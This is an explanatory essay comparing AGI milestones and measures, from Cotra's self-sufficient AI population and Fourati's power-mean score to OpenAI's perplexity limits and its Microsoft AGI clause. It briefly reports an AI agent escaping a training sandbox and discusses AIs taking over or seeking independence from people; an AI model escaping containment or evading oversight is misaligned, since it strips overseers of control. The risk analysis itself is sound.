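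Lifland and colleagues call for action before any of their milestones is reached. They argue that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, AI companies should pause or substantially slow down now, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make such a system safe and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Their trigger is a forecast, which leaves time to prepare but means that a bad forecast could cause an unnecessary pause. The milestone they chose covers only AI research, so their case for a pause does not depend on whether AI can do unrelated tasks such as planning a wedding.

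### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

The researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed a much harder milestone in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter Cotra edits. This milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", is a set of AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would need robots to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and put up buildings. The AIs would also have to make new scientific discoveries as resources ran out.

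The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run every factory but humans still ran some of them, the AIs might not survive without us. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work soon after it becomes possible, so the delay should be no more than a couple of years.

In early 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Before the milestone was fully met, there would be a confusing period in which AIs did most of the research, many robots were at work, and nobody knew whether the few remaining humans could be replaced. Self-sufficiency is in effect an "all" rule for an entire industrial economy, so one missing link in the supply chain could keep it from being met.

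Cotra proposes this milestone because it is easier to picture than a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks", which people interpret in very different ways. It is also directly connected to extinction, since AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would doom themselves. But Cotra does not want anyone to use it as a trigger. AIs might take over the world while they still needed people for physical work, so Cotra writes that safety measures certainly shouldn't wait for it. The milestone is more useful for deciding what to watch for, such as an AI that tries to become less dependent on people.

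Another post in Planned Obsolescence places this milestone in a sequence of stages. Cotra gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, 5% for AI that beats the top human expert in any field, 2.5% for a self-sufficient population, and 0.5% for an irrecoverable loss of control. Cotra expected the second stage to come mainly through the first. If that were the only route, these figures would imply that AI had about a 50% chance of reaching the second stage by the end of 2026 if it reached the first by then.

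In the same post, Cotra was about 80% confident that by the end of the year AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party, and about as confident that it would not be able to organize a wedding with 100 guests or write a publishable paper for a top mathematics journal from scratch. The prediction about the paper now looks too pessimistic, the same mistake the researchers in the 2023 survey made about mathematics.

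### Legg, Hassabis, and Marcus and Brundage

Two founders of Google DeepMind use different standards for AGI, one stricter than the other. Shane Legg has described "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. This requires only typical human ability, but across a wide range of tasks. A model that proves theorems but cannot learn from a month on the job only partly meets this standard, because most people can learn that way. On November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

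Demis Hassabis's standard for AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of exceptional people. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years and has proposed an "Einstein Test". To pass, a system that has learned only what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. Nearly every human would fail this test, and a system could meet Legg's standard and still fail it.

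Passing the Einstein Test would be striking evidence of scientific creativity, but a system could pass and still be unable to run an office, so the result would be weak evidence of broad ability. A failure would be hard to interpret because there may not be enough writing from before 1911 to train a strong model. Neither founder's forecast commits Google DeepMind to do anything when a system meets its standard.

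The ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose for their bet are more specific. They include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three others are to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, all with little or no human help. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

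An AI can therefore fail any two tasks, but it cannot skip all three of the prize-level ones. If it did only the other seven, it would be one task short, and the outcome would depend on whether judges thought its novel deserved a Pulitzer. The result triggers only a payment to charity by the loser, so a delay or dispute would do little harm. Marcus cited the tasks again in September 2026, in reply to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

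### The cost of having many milestones

With so many milestones, people can pick the one that suits them. In late 2026, someone could cite the experts' date of 2050 to sound calm about AI, or the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 to sound alarmed.

Part of that difference is real disagreement. The experts' definition requires less skill than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because AI has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, not the very best. It does add conditions about cost, commercial release and the panel's agreement, and the experts answered about six months earlier, but those differences can hardly account for more than 20 years. The two groups mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve, whereas respondents in the 2023 survey gave dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event.

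A milestone's definition can also change while its name stays similar. The AI Futures Project replaced its "superhuman coder" with the slightly easier Automated Coder, so comparing old forecasts for the first with new forecasts for the second makes progress look faster than it is. In August 2026 the group also clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been making that assumption, but its published materials had implied the opposite. The group also publishes its forecasters' predictions for Top-Expert-Dominating AI back to 2021, which lets readers follow one milestone over time.

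Even "automating AI research" can mean different things. Suppose that AI alone does 10 units of research a month, the best human researchers without AI do 5, and people and AI together do 20. AI passes the AI Futures Project's test, because 10 is more than 5. It fails Cotra's test, which requires that firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. Here, firing them would slow it by half. A company that had promised to bring in safeguards "when AI automates AI research", without saying which test it meant, could cite the test its systems still failed.

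## Scores that combine many abilities into one number

A single score might solve the problem of having too many milestones, because everyone could follow the same number, but its designers must decide how far a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. A plain average is compensatory, meaning that strengths offset weaknesses, so a system that is excellent at mathematics and very poor at remembering can tie with one that is fair at both. Under a weakest-link rule, only the lowest result counts. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about how close an uneven system is to AGI.

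### The ten-domain definition

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it over decades by giving people many different tests and finding which results tended to rise and fall together. Each of the ten domains is worth 10% of a system's total, and only a system with 100% counts as AGI. In October 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models:

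| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, plans, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
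| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quick reactions and fast simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers everyday tasks such as repeating an address from earlier in the day or summarizing the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. It also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and moving a mouse pointer quickly.

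The total rose by 30 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025. None of those points came from speed or the two long-term memory domains, and these three domains account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. A straight line through the two scores would reach 100% in early 2029, but extending it that far assumes that these domains will start to improve.

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so newer models had no official scores. GPT-6 Astra would probably gain points for reasoning, given its results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Long-term memory is the domain most likely to keep current models below 100%, since Todd listed learning from more than about a week of experience as a weakness of April's models.

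Anyone can score a new model, because the definition describes tasks rather than relying on a fixed set of questions. Graders can use the best tests available and reword questions that a developer may have used in training. But they also have to make judgments, such as whether a model's speech sounds natural, so two careful graders could reach different totals. Such differences do little harm in research but would matter a great deal if a contract depended on the last 1%.

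Although the total is an average, a system must score 100% to count as AGI, so strength in other abilities cannot make up for a missing one. A system that lacked only the 1% for musical judgment, which includes telling which of two notes is higher, would not be AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. Many well-educated adults cannot do calculus or keep a beat, so the ten-domain test is stricter than the one-sentence definition it is meant to make precise.

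A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Their weighting counts speed as much as reasoning, and they accept that other weightings would be reasonable. They leave out physical skill because they want to measure mental ability rather than sensors and motors. If they had added it as an eleventh domain and GPT-5 had scored zero on it, the model's total would have been 52%.

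Developers often use a model's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model without long-term memory can reread the whole history of a project at the start of each job, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. In their view, these workarounds make AI look more general than it is. Rereading is slow and expensive, and it stops working once a job has accumulated weeks of detail.

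That is a good reason to test memory directly when asking whether a system has the same range of mental abilities as a person, but a poor reason to discount an ability when judging danger, because the harm can be the same either way. If an AI breaks into a bank, for example, the bank loses the same amount of money whether the AI remembered last week's reconnaissance or read it in a file.

The total can also hide a dangerous strength. No domain covers hacking or biological weapons, and no domain can contribute more than 10%, no matter how far a system exceeds human level. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the later OpenAI model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof could not score higher in that domain.

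Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by defining several other kinds of AI separately. "Pandemic AI" could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, "Cyberwarfare AI" could attack power grids or financial systems, and "Recursive AI" could do all the research needed to build its successors. They note that some of these may arrive before AGI. They attach no action to any definition or total score, so a developer that delayed its safeguards until a system scored 100% would be adding its own rule.

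### Averages that penalize weaknesses

A plain average lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing it with a measure based on the power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable setting *p*. For *n* domain scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the power mean is

*M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) × Σ *x*ᵢ^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Lowering *p* makes the weak domains count for more. Suppose a system scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth, where 1 is human level:

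| *p* | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 0.82 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.72 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.50 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.10 |

At *p* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches as *p* gets close to 0, which is the geometric mean. For ten domains, this is the tenth root of the product of the scores. The harmonic mean is the number of domains divided by the sum of 1/*x*ᵢ. The nine strong domains together add 10 to that sum and the weak one also adds 10, so the result is 10/20, or 0.50, and the weak domain counts as much as the other nine combined. When *p* is minus infinity, only the lowest score matters, as it does under an all-tasks definition.

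Fourati's measure averages *M*ₚ over *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 0.70 for this example. The table shows the results for the ten-domain scores. Its plain average for GPT-5 is 58%, although the published total is 57%.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −1 | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on an arbitrary substitute for zero. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing each zero with one millionth. Using one billionth instead would have given about 8%.

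Fourati's combined measure depends much less on this choice, and a true zero would lower it only to about 22%. But it rises sharply when a system gains a little ability in a domain where it had none. If GPT-5 had scored 1% of human level on memory storage, its plain average would hardly have changed, but the combined measure would have risen to about 36%. Fourati also considers a hypothetical GPT-6 that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its plain average would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its combined measure would be about 54%. A trigger set at 50% would therefore take effect because of a gain in one domain, where the system would still be far below human level.

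The score also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. The published 60% for GPT-5's auditory processing averages full marks for recognizing speech, partial marks for its own voice, and zeros for rhythm, music and distinguishing speech sounds. Fourati's geometric mean of the same parts is almost zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper limit on GPT-5's general competence. The result could also mean that a strict average over a detailed enough list will always be close to zero, since every system lacks some small skill.

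Fourati argues for penalizing weaknesses because mental abilities depend on one another. In people, reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory. Similarly, the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. How far this applies to AI depends on the job. Running a department without long-term memory would be very hard, but proving a theorem in one sitting doesn't require it, so no single value of *p* can suit both jobs.

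Fourati also argues that the measure agrees with difficult outside tests. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10 to 18% that versions of the model scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because the percentages have no common scale. If ARC Prize had included easier puzzles, the same versions of GPT-5 would have scored higher on them.

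The choice of average can reverse a ranking. Fourati applied the measure to four models from 2025 using 17 ordinary benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%, while its plain average was 72%. On the same benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher plain average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% to 57%) but a lower harmonic mean (11% to 17%). GPT-5.1 scored 1% on a very hard mathematics contest, where Claude scored 1.6%, and 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2%. The 0.6-point gap in mathematics lowers GPT-5.1's harmonic mean more than the gap of almost 33 points on screens does, which is hard to defend as a judgment about general ability.

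The choice of *p* does not affect when a system meets the ten-domain definition, because each of these averages is 100% if and only if every score is 100%. The choice matters only for claims about how far AI has come, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI.

Raising *p* would be more useful for judging danger, because the strongest domains then count for more. At plus infinity only the best score matters, as in an "any" rule. Suppose a system scores 1 for hacking and 0.2 in nine other areas. Its arithmetic mean is 0.28, its geometric mean 0.23 and its harmonic mean 0.22, so averages that penalize weaknesses more heavily make this system look safer. Fourati considers only values of *p* up to 1, which makes sense for a measure of balanced progress, and does not propose that anyone act on the result.

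### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's researchers first gave each system a single label and have since moved toward a full profile of its abilities. In the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues sorted systems by generality (narrow or general) and by performance. The performance levels rose from "Emerging", roughly as good as an unskilled person, through "Competent" and "Expert" to "Virtuoso", at the 99th percentile, and "Superhuman", better than everyone. They classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as an Emerging general system and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a Superhuman narrow one.

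The grid did have a category for narrow systems with one extraordinary ability. But a general system's level depended on how well it did most cognitive tasks, so readers could learn little from that level about the tasks it did unusually well or badly. Morris and colleagues discussed the risks of more capable systems but did not commit anyone to act when a system reached a given level.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

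For each faculty, testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a large, representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They would then calculate the share of people the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues want the test questions kept private so that developers cannot train on them, and they want independent checks of the tests and results.

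The company's researchers say that a system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. The researchers thus moved from asking about "most" tasks in 2023 to asking about all ten faculties in 2026, although Morris and Legg helped write both papers.

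Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which raises the share. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in 11. A system could therefore fail this standard and still be better overall than most people.

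A profile reveals weaknesses that a total would hide, but the score for a single faculty can also hide a weakness in one of the abilities it covers. Generation, for example, includes writing, speaking, operating a computer and controlling a body or robot. An AI that writes excellent prose but has no motor control might get a respectable score for generation, depending on how testers combined the results. Burnell and colleagues don't specify a method for combining them, though they suggest that a statistical model may work better than simple addition.

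Burnell and colleagues are also more tolerant of workarounds than Hendrycks and colleagues. They ask what a system can accomplish, not how, and would test it together with its built-in tools. An agent that keeps good notes could then get credit for memory. They acknowledge that a search engine can turn a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching. They would decide such cases test by test, and give the human volunteers the same tools as the AI.

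Percentiles don't show how far a system surpasses the best person in the sample. A system slightly better than everyone at finding security holes would get the same score as one a thousand times better. The profile also leaves out a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. Burnell and colleagues consider these tendencies critical for decisions about releasing a system. So far they have drawn profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They hope the framework will eventually help policymakers, but no policy depends on it.

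### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges results from dozens of benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, coding and science, into one number for each model. A plain average would be unfair because different models have taken different tests, some much harder than others. Epoch AI instead borrows a method from exam design. It assumes that each model has a single ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability:

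expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known results, then rescales *C* to get the index. When models reach the top of one benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the same scale. This is an advantage over the ten-domain total, which stops at 100%.

The index gives each model a single ability value, so it tracks overall progress well but detects uneven abilities poorly. For example, a hacking benchmark and an office-work benchmark might be equally hard and have the same slope. One model scores 73% on both, and another scores 96% on hacking and 50% on office work. If the ability values are fitted by least squares, both models get the same index, although the second is far more dangerous if misused and less useful in an office.

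A weakness lowers the index only if at least one of the benchmarks tests for it. This may help explain why the top-scoring models still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its own staff. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering rank GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in opposite orders, a difference the overall number does not show. The index also has no value that marks human level, so it cannot by itself show that AGI has arrived. Epoch publishes it as information and does not call for any action at a particular score.

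### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers should act at least partly on a single technical measure, perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If *P*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

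log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *P*ᵢ

A lower value means better prediction. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. The geometric mean is the power mean with *p* = 0, here taken over pieces of text instead of abilities.

Pachocki released the log-perplexities of OpenAI's models on a collection of the company's own source code. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, below 0.8 for current models and 0.76 for a newer model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4 and 47% with the newer model.

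Pachocki associates these small numerical differences with large changes in ability. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems appeared one after another in a single thread on its internal chat. Cornelißen reports that Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and thinks nobody may be testing for them. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would hardly keep up.

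Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits". No developer would train a model past an agreed value until methods for understanding and monitoring models reached a named milestone. One such milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) notes that the limits would depend only partly on perplexity, so other measurements could cover some of what perplexity misses.

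This approach has a great advantage over an all-tasks definition, because it can trigger action before AI's weakest abilities catch up. A developer can measure perplexity as soon as pre-training ends, before anyone knows everything the model can do. If lower perplexity reliably brings new abilities, a limit could take effect before dangerous abilities appear.

The biggest problem is that abilities can also improve while perplexity stays the same. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training, the stages after pre-training. GPT-5's ten-domain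 total was more than double GPT-4's, so a trigger set at a perplexity slightly below GPT-4's would have missed a large increase in ability.

An average can also hide a dangerous ability. Only a small part of any collection of code is likely to concern security flaws, so a model could get much better at finding them while its overall perplexity barely changed. Weaknesses are just as hard to see, since a model can predict a page of code well without being able to remember last month's meeting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values.

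Companies are also hard to compare because each splits text into tokens in its own way and tests on its own data. Even OpenAI's own series may be affected by a change in how its models split text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used little test data. An independent body could solve part of the problem by measuring every model per character on the same secret text. It still wouldn't know how low perplexity can go, and near that limit a tiny improvement might represent a large gain in ability.

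Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, responded cautiously. He objected that perplexity does not correlate well with a model's full range of abilities, that developers can game it, and that it could push them toward post-training. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once, though it later shared information about its own perplexity scores. The objection about post-training is the most serious, because the limit would then encourage developers to improve their models in ways it cannot detect. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and criticizes Anthropic for not naming a concrete alternative.

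On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put the idea more broadly in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), their two principles are that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

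The proposal has a condition and an action, but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea, since Pachocki's version would stop developers until they reached a named milestone, but it fairly describes the current situation, in which no developer has to stop at any value of perplexity. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what the company called "a real competitive cost", but it did so because an AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox, not because a model had reached a particular score.

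## OpenAI's AGI definition in its charter, its Microsoft contract and the September 2026 announcement

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also includes a pledge to assist a competitor, which depends on a forecast of when somebody will build AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI by a sum of money instead, and later added a panel of experts. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left users to decide for themselves whether the model was AGI.

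### "Most" economically valuable work

Like the "k of n" rules described earlier, a definition that requires AI to outperform people at "most" work is easier to meet than one that requires it for all work. But it is harder to check, because the answer can depend on how the work is measured. Suppose AI outperforms people at 60% of paid tasks. Those tasks might account for 55% of all wages but only 45% of working hours. AI would then outperform people at most work as measured by tasks or wages, but not by hours, and the charter does not specify which measure to use.

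The total also changes as AI improves. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, employers stop paying people much for it, so it counts for little as economically valuable work. Companies once employed rooms full of clerks to do sums, and nobody would now count that work toward AGI. A system could outperform people at most of the work of 2018 but not at most of the work of 2026. Some forecasters avoid this problem by measuring AI against the work of a fixed year. Aguilera Briones mentions one common threshold, automating more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025.

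Aguilera Briones's June 2026 paper on how to adjudicate claims of AGI rates definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the result of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it specifies how autonomous a system must be, what it compares the system with, and whether it will mean the same thing in a few years. The paper rates the charter's definition "partial" on all five. For example, the definition compares AI with human workers but does not specify in which occupations, at what cost or with how much supervision. It may also be impossible to tell whether AI could do a job until an employer tries using AI for it.

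The autonomy rating seems harsh because the definition begins with "highly autonomous", though it doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough. One person alone chose and rated the definitions, so the ratings are better read as a careful argument than as a measurement.

People also easily drop the word "most" when they restate the charter's definition. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) wrote that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as humans. That version covers more work, but it only requires AI to equal humans, while the charter requires AI to outperform them, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

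### The promise to assist a competitor

OpenAI warns in its charter that the last stage of AGI development could become a race, with too little time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

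This trigger has an advantage over most triggers that mention AGI. It takes effect once AGI is likely, which can be before AI's slowest-developing abilities catch up. Its weakness is that OpenAI has to estimate a rival's chances and judge the rival's values, and is also the company that must then stop competing.

Forecasts also differ too much to settle whether the two-year condition is met. Shane Legg's forecast of a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 would satisfy it if Minimal AGI were close enough to the charter's definition and if a safety-conscious rival of OpenAI were likely to build it. The experts whose median date for AGI was 2050 would presumably say that nobody is close to meeting the condition.

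The pledge also does not apply when several companies are about equally near to AGI, because none of them has come close before OpenAI. Yet this is when competition is most likely to lead companies to drop safety precautions.

The pledge was still in the charter in April 2026, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the charter had not changed since at least March 2019. But OpenAI was still competing. Its launch post for Astra listed the model's scores alongside those of Anthropic's and Google's models. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release.

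### The Microsoft clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal excluded AGI, so Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it. OpenAI later said its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Willison quotes a 2023 satire by the financial columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to benefiting humanity.

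On those terms, OpenAI's board could have cut off Microsoft, its largest investor, from OpenAI's most valuable technology by deciding that a system met the charter's one-sentence definition of AGI. A 2023 agreement was much safer for Microsoft. Under it, according to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, a total of about $100 billion.

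Profit is easier to measure than the ability to do work, but a system can have one without the other. A system that could only program would count as AGI if it could earn $100 billion in profit, while one that outperformed people at everything would not count if competition forced OpenAI to sell it at cost. People could also still dispute whether the test had been met, because it asked for the *ability* to generate the profits, which is a forecast until the money comes in. The test mainly protected investors, since Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI was at least capable of earning enough to pay it in full.

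In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, its Azure cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers, and OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would have kept a license to models and products through 2032, including those that came after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

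"Whichever came first" is a sensible way to handle a condition that might never be met. The research rights would still have run out after 2030 if the experts could not agree or if OpenAI never declared AGI. An AGI condition without a fixed end date can leave the parties waiting indefinitely.

The panel would judge whether AGI had been reached, but outsiders still did not know what criteria it would use. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed, but they did not state the definition. Two months later they dropped the AGI condition.

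OpenAI (2026) announced the amended agreement of April 27 in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before but with a new cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer had a contractual role.

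| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who would decide | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Presumably the charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights to new technology |
| 2023 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights to new technology |
| October 2025 | Unpublished contractual definition | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusive rights, revenue share and research rights |
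| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

### Why the companies chose fixed dates

OpenAI's announcement gives the reasons for the new agreement as simplicity, flexibility and certainty. It doesn't explain why the AGI condition in particular had to go, but the condition made the contract very hard to value. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $1 billion at the end of each of the next five years, and the payments stop for good once a panel verifies AGI. If Microsoft thinks there is a 5% chance of this each year, it expects to receive

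0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵ ≈ $4.3 billion

If OpenAI thinks the chance is 25% a year, it expects to pay about $2.3 billion. With fixed dates, both companies know the figure is $5 billion.

Such a disagreement makes an AGI clause easy to sign, because each side thinks it is getting a good deal. The disagreement becomes a problem as AI improves and the two sides have to agree on whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI would have gained from an early decision that it had, and Microsoft from a late one, and billions of dollars could have depended on how the experts interpreted the definition. This is an inference from the companies' interests, since neither has described the negotiations.

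The first version of the clause was meant to keep AGI out of an investor's commercial control. The companies gradually gave up that protection, and under the current agreement Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models through 2032 no matter what they can do. No version was a safety measure in the usual sense, because none would have required OpenAI to test a system, restrict access to it or slow down.

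### What Brockman, OpenAI and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing beforehand, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

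Brockman went further when speaking for himself, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to the AGI Society. Fried also reports that Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. When reporters asked whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival, he answered, "I think it might be about this model," and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

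He was more tentative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said that the decisive model might be the previous one, Astra or the next one, and that "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". He also said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but that it had not happened that way.

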